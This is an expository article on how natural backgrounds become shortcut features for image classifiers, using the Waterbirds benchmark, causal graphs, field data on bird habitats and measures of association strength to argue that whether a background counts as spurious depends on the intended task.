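# World-induced spurious correlations: how natural backgrounds become shortcuts in image classification

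## What a misleading background is

A misleading background is scenery that an image classifier uses to identify the object in front of it. An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list. In the standard example, the classes are waterbirds (ducks, gulls) and landbirds (sparrows, woodpeckers). Most photographs of waterbirds show water in the background (every pixel outside the bird), and most photographs of landbirds show land. A classifier can therefore sort most of the pictures correctly without using the foreground (the pixels of the bird). Nobody would notice this on ordinary photographs, but the same classifier may well output "waterbird" for a woodpecker in front of a lake.

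Waterbirds appear on water more often than landbirds do, so the link between bird and background is real. Researchers still call the correlation spurious because the task is to name the bird, and, as *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann et al., 2024) points out, a landbird in front of water is still a landbird.

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, turned the example into a benchmark. They combined bird photographs from one collection with landscape photographs from another and called the result Waterbirds. It has 4,795 training images, which fall into four groups by bird and background:

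| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 |

In both classes, about 95% of the birds have their usual background, and this share is the association strength. The other 240 images are atypical photographs, which show a bird against the usual background of the opposite class.

Sagawa and colleagues trained a standard neural network on these images. It classified 97.3% of new images correctly when the four groups were weighted by their share of the training data, but only 60.0% in the group where it did worst. *Feature Matching Intervention* (2025) left all images of landbirds in front of water out of the training data, then tested on only those images. Models trained the standard way classified an average of 54.8% of them correctly over five runs, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

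### How a classifier is trained and tested

To train a classifier, a developer starts from photographs that already carry labels, in this case one word each. The classifier is a function *f* with millions of adjustable numbers, its parameters. A loss function turns each of its answers into a penalty, small when *f* gives the correct class a high probability and large when it does not. Training changes the parameters in many small steps so as to make the average penalty over the *n* training photographs as low as possible:

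average loss = (1/n) × [ loss(f(x₁), y₁) + … + loss(f(xₙ), yₙ) ]

Here xᵢ is the i-th photograph and yᵢ its label. The textbook name for this procedure is empirical risk minimisation.

This formula uses only pixels and labels. No term separates the bird's pixels from the lake's, and the label "waterbird" doesn't indicate where the bird is or what makes it a waterbird. Any rule that turns these pixels into these labels will do. A rule that ignores the bird and answers "waterbird" whenever there is water would classify 4,555 of the 4,795 training images correctly (95.0%).

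The 240 atypical photographs contradict the water rule, but they are weak evidence against it. Every photograph counts equally in the average, so the 56 waterbirds on land make up only 1.2% of it. A large network can also memorise a few exceptions individually. The standard network of Sagawa and colleagues classified every training image correctly in all four groups, but only 60.0% of new images in its worst group. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) makes the stronger, more general claim that infinitely many functions fit any fixed training set perfectly, and that developers have limited control over which one training finds.

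Researchers usually test a classifier by splitting the available photographs at random into a training set and a test set, then measuring accuracy on the test set. This is a good check for memorisation because the test photographs are new, but it can easily miss reliance on the background, since both sets come from the same source and the water is in both.

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, show this with a toy problem in which they trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In training, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve that problem: go by shape, count the white pixels (the moons were smaller), or go by position. All three also score well on new pictures with the same layout, so testing on such pictures cannot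 reveal which rule the network learned. When the researchers put the shapes in other positions, the network's accuracy fell to chance, which showed that it had learned to go by position. Most people would say that shape was the intended rule, but Geirhos and colleagues stress that a network cannot infer this from the training data.

*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) observes that test data often contain the same spurious correlations as the training data, so average accuracy overstates how well a model will do elsewhere. A classifier can look excellent on average even if it often fails on an atypical group. With the Waterbirds counts, a model that misclassifies 40% of waterbirds on land and nothing else loses about half a percentage point of average accuracy. If it instead misclassifies 40% of landbirds on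 water, it loses about one and a half points.

In *Understanding the Effects of Distractors on Reasoning Vision-Language Models*, Bae, Ok and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of supplying the missing instruction. They used four models trained on images and text together, which can take a task description in words and write out their reasoning before they answer. Each model did the Waterbirds task twice, once with an ordinary prompt and once with an added instruction to base the answer on the bird and disregard the background. The instruction raised accuracy by 1.8 to 4.0 percentage points, so some of the errors do seem to come from not telling the model which evidence to use. The gain is modest, though, and Bae and colleagues describe the method as limited.

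### A definition of spurious correlation

Many papers use "spurious" loosely, but Steinmann and colleagues define it in a few parts. The later discussion of backgrounds depends on keeping those parts separate.

A ground-truth distribution, P_gt, describes how features occur together in the world before anyone collects data. A feature can be anything from a single raw pixel to the colour of a wing. Nobody can sample from P_gt directly, so developers sample from a distorted version, P. The distortion comes from how people gather data, such as which places photographers visit or which websites an automated download covers. A data set is a collection of samples from P. In this scheme, the difference between P and P_gt contains all the errors of data collection.

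A task is a map from a set of input features to a set of target features, with no feature in both sets. For the bird classifier, the input features are whatever the photograph shows, and the target is the single feature "waterbird or landbird". A correlation function c assigns each pair of features a number between 0 and 1, with higher numbers for features that are more strongly associated. The definition does not depend on a particular measure, but the most common choice is Pearson's coefficient, which captures linear relationships.

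The last ingredient is the set of relevant features, F_relevant, a subset of the inputs. It contains the features that count as solving the task in the intended way. With that in place the definition is short:

c(fᵢ, fⱼ) is spurious if fⱼ is a target feature and fᵢ is an input feature outside F_relevant.

Water is an input feature that correlates with the target but lies outside the relevant set, so its correlation with "waterbird" is spurious. Unlike the usual definition in statistics, this one does not depend on whether the correlation is causal.

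The strength of a correlation doesn't determine whether it is spurious, though definitions differ on this. In *The Clever Hans Mirage*, Jiang, Xie and colleagues (2024) define a spurious correlation as one between a class and an attribute that is "non-predictive" of it, where the same attribute appears with more than one class in the training data. Taken literally, this fits Waterbirds badly, because the background there predicts the class 95% of the time. "Non-predictive" has to mean something like "not predictive once conditions change", and Jiang and colleagues do say elsewhere that spurious features tend to change when real-world data shift. Steinmann and colleagues object to this kind of definition because a correlation can be spurious even with a coefficient of exactly one.

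A background still seems to count as spurious when it matches the label in every training image, which is when it is most dangerous. If every waterbird in a training set is on water and every landbird on land, the data contain no evidence about whether the labels refer to the birds or the backgrounds. This extreme case has practical importance. Roder and Schweighofer (2026) test their remedy on it in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, using training data in which no image breaks the correlation.

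A limitation of the definition is that it takes the relevant set as given, leaving whoever specifies the task to decide what belongs in it. The set is also hard to write down. It has to consist of higher-level features, such as the shape of the bill or the webbing of the feet, rather than a fixed list of pixels, because the same corner of the frame can show a wing in one photograph and a reed bed in the next. A classifier that receives only pixels doesn't get those features as separate inputs.

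### Correlations from the world and correlations from sampling

A spurious correlation can enter a data set in two ways, and Steinmann and colleagues name them after their origins.

The link between bird type and habitat is an example of a world-induced correlation. Waterbirds appear on water more often than landbirds do in P_gt, the distribution that exists before anyone takes a photograph, so the correlation does not come from a flaw in data collection. It is spurious only because the task is to classify the bird by its own characteristics.

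Delzer and Bender use a photographer's signature as their example of a sampling-induced correlation. Suppose all the waterbird pictures in a data set have a signature in the corner and none of the landbird pictures do, perhaps because one professional took all the waterbird pictures. A classifier could then sort the images by the signature. This correlation comes from how the data was collected, not from any relationship between birds and signatures in the world. Delzer and Bender also cite a well-known real classifier that recognised horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the image.

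Careful, representative sampling, the normal advice for improving a data set, removes only one of the two kinds. If a developer could sample P_gt itself without distortion, the signature would stop being informative, but the habitat would stay as informative as it is in nature. Collecting more data does not help much either. Geirhos and colleagues note that many opportunities for shortcuts follow from natural relationships, such as cows standing on grass, and do not disappear when a data set grows by orders of magnitude.

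The Waterbirds benchmark doesn't quite fit this scheme. It imitates a world-induced correlation, but its creators pasted the birds onto the backgrounds and chose the 95% proportion themselves rather than measuring where birds live. Strictly by the definition, then, the correlation is sampling-induced, and Steinmann and colleagues list research data sets of this sort among the deliberately induced cases.

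### From a correlation in the data to a shortcut in the model

A spurious correlation is a property of the data, and a model that bases its decisions on one is using what Steinmann and colleagues call a shortcut. The correlation makes a shortcut possible but not inevitable, since a model could in principle learn to use the relevant features alone. Sagawa and colleagues trained networks of one design on the same Waterbirds images, with the same spurious correlation, but used different training procedures. Accuracy in the worst group ranged from 6.7% to 86.0%.

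Classifiers also rely on shortcuts to different degrees. One that used only the background would get every atypical photograph wrong, so its accuracy in those groups would be zero. Networks that score 54.8% or 60.0% there still do poorly, but they presumably combine evidence from the bird with evidence from the background and give the background too much weight.

The problem is also called "Clever Hans behaviour", after a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to involuntary cues from the people around it. Some machine-learning papers, including Delzer and Bender's, call the misleading feature a "confounder". Steinmann and colleagues advise against this because the word already means a common cause of two things in the study of causes.

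A shortcut causes errors when the background no longer matches the class. This happens most drastically under a distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. The Waterbirds dataset includes such a shift by design. *Transfer Learning under Group-Label Shift* (2025) describes a training set in which 95% of the birds have their usual background, and a test set balanced across all combinations of bird and background. This shift lowers the accuracy of the rule "water means waterbird" from 95% to 50%, but it doesn't affect a rule that uses only the bird, because the birds are no harder to recognise than before.

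One way to detect a shortcut is therefore to compare a model's accuracy before and after such a shift, as Steinmann and colleagues note. Without a shift, a world-induced shortcut can go unnoticed for a long time. As long as people photograph birds in the usual places, the mix of birds and backgrounds stays the same as in training, and the model's errors fall on the few birds photographed elsewhere.

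## How habitats become tied to classes in the world

A bird's body largely determines where it lives. Webbed feet and a broad bill suit a duck to feeding on water, while a stiff tail and chisel-shaped bill suit a woodpecker to tree trunks. Each bird spends most of its time where it can feed, so photos of it usually include the lake or forest too. Biologists have measured several of these links and found none perfectly reliable, so the natural correlation between bird and background may be weaker than the standard example suggests.

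### From the body to the background

*Assessing the predictive value of morphological traits on primary lifestyle of birds* (Madrigal-Roca and Paiva, 2024) tested how well eleven body measurements, including beak length, wing length and mass, predict how a bird species lives. Each species was classed as living mainly in the air, on perches such as trees, on the ground or in water, or as a generalist that combines several of these. The data covered 11,009 species, nearly all living birds. On species left out of training, the best model was right 84% of the time, compared with 59% for always guessing "perching". It correctly classified 84% of the aquatic species but only 35% of the generalists.

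The link between a bird's body and its habitat can be very loose. *ExMap* (2024) lists mallards and gulls among the species labelled as waterbirds in the Waterbirds benchmark. Mallards fit the label well. *Movement patterns of a keystone waterbird species are highly predictable* reports that 95% of the positions of GPS-tracked mallards were within 38 metres of water.

Gulls fit this pattern less well because their habitat use varies between colonies and between closely related species. Spelt, Williamson and colleagues (2019), in *Habitat use of urban-nesting lesser black-backed gulls during the breeding season*, tracked twelve gulls that nested in the city of Bristol, about 10 km from the sea. Of 21,143 recorded positions away from the nesting area, five were at sea, all from one short trip by one bird. The gulls spent their time away from the nest in streets, on waste sites and in fields.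 At another colony of the same species, *Land or sea* found that 68.5% of 1,038 foraging trips were entirely at sea and 21.2% entirely on land. *Closely related gull species show contrasting foraging strategies in an urban environment* found that great black-backed gulls mostly used the sea, while herring gulls mostly used the city.

How strongly waterbirds are associated with water in nature depends on the species, colony and season. *ExMap* describes the benchmark's 95% as a distribution that may arise in real data. That is plausible for mallards, but a representative set of photographs of the Bristol gulls would mostly show roofs, roads and grass in the background.

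The background of a photograph depends on where the photographer stands as well as on the animal's habitat. A duck on the bank can be photographed against water from one side or a meadow from the other. Photographs may also show a slightly stronger association between mallards and water than exists across day and night, because most people photograph birds by day, when the tracked mallards were on average 6.7 metres from water, compared with 11.4 metres at night.

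### The causal graph and its confounder

A causal graph is a diagram in which an arrow from one variable to another means that changing the first would change the second. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* draws one for the bird example with three variables: the bird's characteristics (its appearance and abilities), its environment, and its class. One arrow runs from the characteristics to the environment, because a bird's body influences where it lives, and another runs from the characteristics to the class, because they determine whether the bird is a waterbird or a landbird.

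No arrow connects environment and class, but the two are correlated because they share a cause, called a confounder. In this strict sense, the confounder is the bird itself, which is what the classifier should use.

The graph also has a consequence for prediction:

P(class | characteristics, environment) = P(class | characteristics)

Someone who knew the bird's characteristics exactly would learn nothing more about its class from the lake. A classifier rarely receives such complete information. The bird may be small, blurred or half hidden by reeds, and then the lake provides extra information about its class.

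Problems start with an intervention, in which somebody sets a variable from outside and overrides its normal causes. If a rescue centre releases a woodpecker beside a lake, the bird's environment no longer depends on its body. If this happens with enough birds, the correlation between environment and class disappears, while bills and feet remain as informative about class as before.

A correlation can be fragile in this way without any confounder. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026), which plants misleading cues in texts, uses a hidden common cause to generate one kind of cue and the label itself to generate another. Steinmann and colleagues illustrate the point with a chain, A → B → C. For birds, A could be the bird's characteristics, B the habitat and C the background in the photograph. No variable in the chain is a common cause of the other two. The background still predicts the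 habitat, and through it the bird, until somebody replaces the background. The new background depends on whoever chose it and carries no information about the habitat or the bird's characteristics.

Steinmann and colleagues describe the chain slightly differently, writing that predicting B from C becomes unreliable when someone intervenes on B. By the usual rules for causal graphs this looks like a slip, because C still follows B when someone sets B, so C can still be used to predict B. The prediction breaks when someone sets C. Their other example, predicting C from A, does break under an intervention on C, and it remains true that removing confounders doesn't remove every possible shortcut.

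In *Spurious Correlations and Where to Find Them*, Sreekumar and Boddeti (2023) built close to the simplest case in which this can happen. They used two binary variables, A and B, where A influences B and there is no confounder, and generated points whose positions depended on both. A network had to recover A and B from the positions. It could use B's effect on the positions to predict A, which works in ordinary samples because B depends on A, but fails in interventional samples, where the researchers set B independently of A.

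They then varied the share of interventional samples in training. On an easy version of the task, standard training avoided the shortcut until about 99% of the samples were ordinary. On a harder version, where A's trace was more complicated than B's, the networks relied on the shortcut less as the interventional share grew. Interventional samples have roughly the same role here as atypical photographs in the bird example.

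Class and characteristics could arguably be one variable, since "waterbird" may be just a name for certain characteristics. The graph would then be bird → habitat → background, with no confounder. In either graph, the background no longer reliably predicts the class once somebody moves the bird or swaps the scenery.

### Why a larger sample keeps the correlation

Suppose the association strength in nature is 90%, and a developer samples from nature without distortion. Among 10,000 photographs, about 1,000 would be atypical. This count would vary by chance, with a standard deviation of √(10,000 × 0.9 × 0.1) = 30, so nearly every such sample would contain between 900 and 1,100 atypical photographs. Among a million photographs, about 100,000 would be atypical, and their share would almost always lie between 9.9% and 10.1%.

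The atypical share therefore stays near 10% as the dataset grows, with less random variation. The rule "water means waterbird" scores 90% on both the small set and the large one. The larger set has more counterexamples, and 100,000 pictures of birds in unusual places may well help a network learn what such birds look like, but they still carry a tenth of the weight in the average loss.

Correlations that arise by chance, by contrast, tend to shrink as the dataset grows. Suppose a photograph of either class has a 50% chance of showing a cloudy sky. With 50 photographs per class, a gap of 10 percentage points between the classes would be unremarkable, but with 5,000 per class the typical gap is about one point. Adding pictures from other photographers removes the correlation with the photographer's signature, but adding more from the same photographer does not.

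| Source of the correlation | More photographs from the same sources | More faithful sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Chance in a small sample | Shrinks it | Little effect without more photographs |
| A signature on one class | Leaves it | Removes it |
| Habitat | Leaves it | Leaves it |

In a faithful sample, waterbirds on water are common because they are common in nature, not because the data over-represent them. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024) leave out this effect of habitat in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*. They trace spurious correlations mostly to selection bias in data sets, and the problems they describe are real: small data sets that several rules fit equally well, groups that the data over-represent, and sampling noise that keeps the data from reflecting the real distribution.

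Ye and colleagues write only that spurious correlations "often" stem from selection bias, and their opening description allows for a relationship confounded by an outside variable. But they don't return to that possibility when they explain where the correlations come from.

Goldman and Tsotsos (2024), in *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction*, also argue that collecting more images will not help, but for a different reason. They think representative sampling is infeasible in most domains. Nobody can list all possible photographs and draw from the list at random, so developers use something closer to quota sampling. They choose the classes, often set a number of images for each, and fill the quotas from search engines or with their own cameras. Collecting more images this way does not remove the bias in the procedure. This is a good argument about distorted samples, but the correlation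 between classes and habitats would remain even in a representative sample.

### What photographers add and take away

Photographers choose places, angles and seasons, so a real data set can show a stronger or a weaker association than nature does. A small calculation gives a sense of the size of the effect. Let q be the natural share of atypical scenes, and suppose people are r times as likely to photograph and share an atypical scene as a typical one. The atypical share in the data set is then:

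rq / (rq + 1 − q)

Suppose q = 10%. If people are twice as likely to photograph a sparrow at the edge of a pond as a sparrow in a hedge, r is 2 for that kind of scene. If r is 2 for all atypical scenes, their share rises to 18% and the association strength falls from 90% to 82%. If people are instead half as likely to photograph atypical scenes, such as a duck in a car park, the share falls to 5% and the strength rises to 95%.

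In a data set with that 95%, the correlation comes mostly from the world and partly from the sampling. The categories "world-induced" and "sampling-induced" provide no way to separate the two parts. It seems more useful to ask how much the correlation's strength in the data differs from its strength in nature than to insist on a single origin.

Field data give some idea of which habitats human observers overrepresent. *Satellite Tracking and Citizen Science Provide Complementary Insights* (Dong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared 105,630 satellite positions from 22 Eastern Buzzards with 25,651 records of the same species from public databases, mostly sightings by birdwatchers. During migration, the habitat around the tracked birds was mainly savanna (40.9%) and cropland (35.0%), whereas around the public records it was mainly urban land (25.2%), water (21.1%) and cropland (17.7%).

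The two landscapes had a similarity index of 0.545 on a scale from 0 to 1. When shares add up to 100%, this index is the sum of the smaller of the two shares for each land type, so only a little over half of the landscape matched. If photographs follow sightings, they will show the buzzard, a landbird, near water more often than it is actually there, which would weaken the natural association between the bird and land.

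This evidence is only suggestive, because the tracked buzzards were rescued birds released in eastern China and the public records may include other populations. Dong and colleagues also measured the land within 20 km of each position, which is far more than a photograph of a bird shows.

Volunteers photograph only some of the birds they see, so photographs are a further selection from sightings. *Maximizing citizen scientists' contribution to automated species recognition* reports that volunteers attach images to bird observations less often than to observations of plants or fungi. *Large-bodied birds are over-represented in unstructured citizen science data* compares iNaturalist, where volunteers mostly upload photographs, with eBird, where they mostly submit checklists, and finds that large birds and birds in flocks are over-represented on iNaturalist. Aquatic species tended to be the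 heaviest group in Madrigal-Roca and Paiva's data, so photo collections probably over-represent waterbirds. That changes the balance between the classes, but not necessarily the backgrounds within each class.

*Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets* (2024) shows that large image collections also differ markedly in which objects they contain, so they cannot all represent the same world accurately. Goldman and Tsotsos list several likely reasons, including where people take pictures, how they frame and light them, and the convenience of search engines.

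Comparing the backgrounds in a data set with field observations of the same species in the same region and season would separate nature's contribution from the photographers'. Singha Roy, Tingley and Dorin (2023), in *Image background assessment as a novel technique for insect microhabitat identification*, developed a method that could supply the photographic side of this comparison. They took over 9,000 photographs of three insect species from an Australian biodiversity database, used software to remove the insect from each one, and classified the remaining background as natural or human-made. Removing the insect mattered because a classifier might otherwise recognise the species and infer the habitat from it, the reverse of inferring a bird's species from its background.

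When backgrounds were classified by hand, 95% of drone flies, 89% of honey bees and 70% of European wasps had natural ones. The software gave 94%, 87% and 63%. Backgrounds evidently differ by species as the insects' habits would suggest. But Singha Roy and colleagues acknowledge that the figures describe where people meet insects. Without tracking data, nobody can tell how far that differs from where the insects live.

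GPS tags can show which habitats birds use. Where there are no tags, researchers can match sightings to a land-cover map. In *Opportunistic citizen science data reveals habitat selection of lesser black‐backed gulls*, Lánczos, Végvári and colleagues (2023) did this with over a decade of Hungarian records and found that the gulls favoured landfills, rivers and lakes and avoided arable land. They conclude that such records can give a representative picture for rare and moderately common birds. The buzzard comparison is a reason to be careful with that conclusion. There still seems to be no study that compares photographic backgrounds with tracked positions for both waterbirds and landbirds.

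### Measuring the strength of the association

Association strength, the share of photographs with the usual background for their class, is easy to understand, but even with perfect data it can mislead when one class dominates. Suppose 90% of the birds are landbirds, 90% of the backgrounds are land, and bird type and background are independent. The share of matching photographs is still 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%.

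The remedy is to compare each background with the overall class mix, which statisticians call the marginal distribution. *UNMASK* (2026), a paper on text classifiers, defines a spurious correlation between a class y and an attribute a by this comparison:

P(y | a) ≠ P(y)

Water is associated with the class "waterbird" in the Waterbirds training set, where 85% of the images with water show a waterbird, compared with 23% of all images.

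In *Rethinking Debiasing*, Kuang, Wang and colleagues (2024) review measures used in earlier papers, including the probability of the background given the class and the probability of the class given the background. These can differ on the same data. In Waterbirds, 95% of the waterbirds are on water, but only 85% of the birds on water are waterbirds, because landbirds are much more numerous. Kuang and colleagues prefer to condition on the background, since it is usually easier for a model to learn than the class, but they object that neither probability accounts for how common each class is overall.

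A third measure is conditional entropy, the uncertainty about the class that remains once the background is known. It can miss a large change. If 80% of all birds are landbirds but only 20% of birds near water are, learning that a bird is near water reverses the odds but leaves the uncertainty unchanged.

Their own measure, the magnitude of the bias, is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way to quantify how far one probability distribution lies from another:

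magnitude(a) = Σ P(y) × log [ P(y) / P(y | a) ], summed over the classes y

The measure is zero when the background leaves the class mix unchanged, and infinite when some class never appears with that background. With natural logarithms, the Waterbirds counts give 0.96 for water and 0.43 for land. Water has the higher value because it is associated with the rarer class and so shifts the odds further.

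Magnitude describes one background at a time. To describe a whole data set, Kuang and colleagues add prevalence, the share of examples that contain any feature whose magnitude exceeds a chosen threshold. At a threshold of 0.1, both Waterbirds backgrounds count as biased, and every image has one of them, so the prevalence is 1. Kuang and colleagues report the same value for the usual benchmarks. They found lower values for two real data sets: 0.08 for COCO, a large collection of photographs from the internet, and 0.15 for COMPAS, a table of risk scores for people convicted of crimes. The magnitudes in these two data sets were also well below those in the benchmarks.

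They also give a mathematical reason to expect low prevalence. With two classes and two backgrounds, both backgrounds can be highly informative only if the classes and the backgrounds occur in nearly the same proportions. Suppose 25% of the birds are waterbirds but only 1% of the photographs show water. Even if every photograph with water showed a waterbird, a land background would raise the probability of a landbird only from 75% to 75.8%. The Waterbirds dataset avoids this by design, with 23% waterbirds and 26% water backgrounds.

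It is unclear how far the finding carries over to habitats. The real data sets that Kuang and colleagues measured concern people, and they report that one of them, the CelebA collection of celebrity faces, has the same lopsided pattern as the benchmarks. Habitat might be another exception. If most waterbirds live on water and most landbirds on land, the proportion of each kind of bird will roughly match the proportion of its background without anyone arranging it.

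Many bird photographs, however, show neither habitat. The background may be open sky, a garden feeder or a green blur, and if such backgrounds are about equally common for both classes, they are little help in predicting the class. Kuang and colleagues call examples without any biased feature "bias-neutral". Waterbirds has no such examples, but an ordinary collection of bird photographs probably has enough to bring its prevalence below 1, though how far below would have to be measured.

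## How the intended task decides which features count

The same labeled photographs can serve two different tasks. If every waterbird in a training set is on water and every landbird is on land, the labels fit the habitats as well as the birds. Steinmann and colleagues point out that a developer might want the model to classify by habitat. In that case, the water would be relevant and the bird's body would be the spurious cue.

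The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) calls training sets like this "underspecified" and warns that papers reporting success on them usually rely on a hidden assumption about the task.

The textbook recommends finding out which feature a model has learned by testing it on examples in which the features disagree. A tester labels each example twice, here once by bird and once by background, and measures the model's accuracy against both sets of labels. With two classes, any answer that is wrong for an atypical photograph under one set of labels is right under the other. The standard network of Sagawa and colleagues classified the bird correctly in 60.0% of the images in its worst group, so its accuracy on those images would be 40.0% if they were labeled by background.

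### One photograph, three tasks

Take a photograph of a mallard standing in a car park. Three developers could each want something different from it.

Suppose a developer wants a program that identifies bird species from their bodies. The shape of the bill, the plumage and the feet are relevant to this task, but tarmac and cars in the background are not. Testing the program requires photographs in which each species appears equally often against each kind of background, so that the background carries no information about the species. The developer should also check accuracy for each combination of species and background.

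Another developer runs a bird survey with cameras at fixed sites and wants the most probable species for each picture. The habitat, region and date are relevant along with the bird's body, because they all change the odds. The right test set is a random sample of the survey's pictures, with experts' identifications. Balancing the backgrounds would be a mistake here, since it would remove information that the model is supposed to use. The model should still not rely on features that predict the species only because of how the cameras are set up. If one camera overlooks a duck pond and stamps its pictures in an unusual typeface, the typeface predicts ducks, but it will stop doing so if somebody moves the camera.

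A third developer maps land use and wants the model to identify the habitat, so the correct answer is "car park". The tarmac and painted lines are now relevant, and the duck is misleading because it could push the model towards "pond". The test set should include habitats with unexpected animals and habitats with no animals. Singha Roy and colleagues needed such a habitat classifier for their insect study, and removed the insect from every photograph as a precaution.

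| Task | Correct answer | Relevant features | Test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the species from its body | Mallard | Bill, plumage, feet | Every species equally often on every background |
| Estimate the most probable species at a survey site | Mallard | Body, habitat, region, date | Random sample of the survey's own pictures |
| Classify the habitat | Car park | Tarmac, painted lines, cars | Habitats with unexpected animals or none |

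For the survey, the habitat matters most when the bird is hard to see. If a species looks the same wherever it stands, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence, gives

P(species | bird's pixels, habitat) ∝ P(bird's pixels | species) × P(species | habitat)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". Suppose feral pigeons are 50 times as common as mallards in the car parks of the survey, and no other species comes into question. If the bird is a blur that a mallard would produce four times as often as a pigeon would, the odds are still 50 to 4 in favour of a pigeon, which makes a pigeon about 93% likely. In a sharp photograph the bird's pixels might be 10,000 times as likely for a mallard, and then the odds are 200 to 1 for the mallard. A good survey model would get the blurred mallard wrong. That is the price of a sensible policy, because most blurs like it in car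 parks are pigeons.

### Habitat as evidence in practice

Birdwatchers use habitat in this way. All About Birds' *Bird ID Skills* (2009), a guide from the Cornell Lab of Ornithology, recommends considering habitat both first and last when identifying a bird. For example, several North American sparrows have rusty heads and are hard to tell apart, but one in a reed bed is probably a swamp sparrow, one in a pine wood is more likely a chipping sparrow, and one along a fencerow could well be a field sparrow. A video lesson from All About Birds teaches birdwatchers to note the habitat first, then study the bird's size and shape, colour pattern and behaviour, and finally check whether the species they have in mind could occur in that habitat at that time of year.

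The guide also warns that people who accept only the birds they expect will have a hard time finding rare ones, and that birds do stray, sometimes very far. It advises comparing the bird with the likely species first and, if none matches, starting to take notes. The bird's body can therefore outweigh its habitat as evidence, as it does in the sharp photograph of the mallard.

Species-recognition software often uses coordinates in a similar way. *Generating Binary Species Range Maps* (2024) describes the usual method, in which a separate model estimates where each species lives and the program lowers the image classifier's score for any species that is unlikely at the photograph's location. *RANGE* (2025) tests this method on photographs of 8,142 species. The image classifier alone was right 66.1% of the time, and every location model in the comparison improved on that accuracy.

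PlantCLEF, an annual plant-identification contest, closely matches the survey task. Entrants in 2026 had to list every species in 2,105 photographs of plots half a metre square. For training they had 1.4 million photographs of 7,806 species, most of which showed a single plant. *Multi-Scale ViT Inference with Habitat-Fit Priors and kNN Retrieval* (Erten, Gustineli and Cheung, 2026) describes the third-placed entry, which lowers the score of species whose known locations and altitudes do not fit the plot. In tests of each part of the system, this step and the analysis of each picture at several scales made the largest differences. The entry also combines predictions from photographs of the same plot on different dates, which provide evidence from outside the picture.

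The entry scored 0.439 on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed species and wrongly reported ones, so the task is far from solved. The plots come from the same part of Europe as the training data, so the result supports using habitat in a survey of that region but provides little evidence for using it to identify a plant far outside its usual range.

Coordinates and background pixels are both evidence about where the organism is rather than about its body, so they raise the same question of relevance. But a program that receives coordinates separately from the image can give them a chosen weight, whereas an ordinary image classifier receives bird and background mixed together.

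### The background-replacement question

A common test of whether the background matters is to ask whether the correct label would change if someone replaced only the background. It would change in the habitat task but not in the species-naming task, since a mallard in front of a lake is still a mallard. It would not change in the survey task either, because editing the picture does not change which species was present at the site.

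So the question has the same answer for species naming, where the model should not use habitat, and for the survey, where habitat is useful evidence. The answer can show that habitat does not define the species, but not whether a model may use habitat to estimate the species.

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, separate two things that the question runs together: how the true label behaves when part of the input changes, and how the prediction should behave. They express the requirement on the prediction formally. Let X(z) be the photograph that would have resulted with background z and everything else unchanged. A classifier f is counterfactually invariant to the background if

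f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all backgrounds z and z′

A model that names species from their bodies should meet this condition. A survey model should violate it, at least for unclear pictures, because replacing the car park with a lake should raise the probability of a mallard even though the bird has not changed. A mallard is still a mallard against any background, but whether the prediction should change with the background depends on the task the analyst chooses. Veitch and colleagues therefore call spuriousness a "problem-specific judgement" that analysts have to make for their own use case.

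The same gap exists in text. In *Informativeness and Invariance*, Eisenstein (2022) points out that the sentiment of a film review should be invariant to the actors' names but is not independent of them, presumably because some actors tend to appear in better films. His main example is an artificial set of short restaurant reviews whose writers tend to like pizza and dislike sushi. The share of pizza reviews that are positive is (1 + α)/2, where α sets the strength of this preference. With α = 0.9 the share is 95%, the same association strength as in Waterbirds. The word "pizza" is then an excellent predictor of praise, even though replacing it with "sushi" would not turn praise into criticism. In another population α could be negative, and a model that relied on the word would mostly be wrong.

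Eisenstein also shows that, conversely, a word can affect a review's meaning without being correlated with its sentiment. Suppose half of all reviews contain a negation, and praise and criticism use it equally often. Then "was delicious" and "wasn't delicious" are equally common, so the word "delicious" on its own carries no information about sentiment, even though changing it would still change the meaning. Whether a word is evidence for the label and whether replacing it would change the meaning are therefore separate questions, and the answer to one can't be inferred from the other.

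### Where the model will be used and what errors cost

If the replacement question doesn't settle whether the model may use habitat, we can decide based on how often birds appear against their usual background where the model will be used, and how bad each kind of mistake is.

Suppose one rule uses only the bird's body and is right 85% of the time on every background. Another uses only the habitat and is right whenever the bird has its usual background. Among 10,000 birds with an association strength of 95%, the body rule makes 1,500 errors and the habitat rule makes 500. Among 10,000 birds spread evenly over both backgrounds, the body rule still makes 1,500 errors, but the habitat rule makes 5,000. The habitat rule makes fewer errors whenever the association strength is above 85%. Real classifiers can do better than either rule by giving the body more weight when the picture is clear.

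*Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) defines a spurious correlation as statistical but not causal, and proves for a type of regression that relying on one can improve performance when new data come from the same distribution as the training data. Veitch and colleagues consider a change in distribution where only the non-causal link between background and class shifts, while the causal relationships and the mix of classes stay the same. They prove that, under some further conditions, the invariant classifier with the lowest loss in the old setting also has the lowest loss of all invariant classifiers in the new one, so a developer can choose it without any data from the new setting. This guarantee only compares invariant classifiers, and a classifier that uses the background may well do better where the old association still holds.

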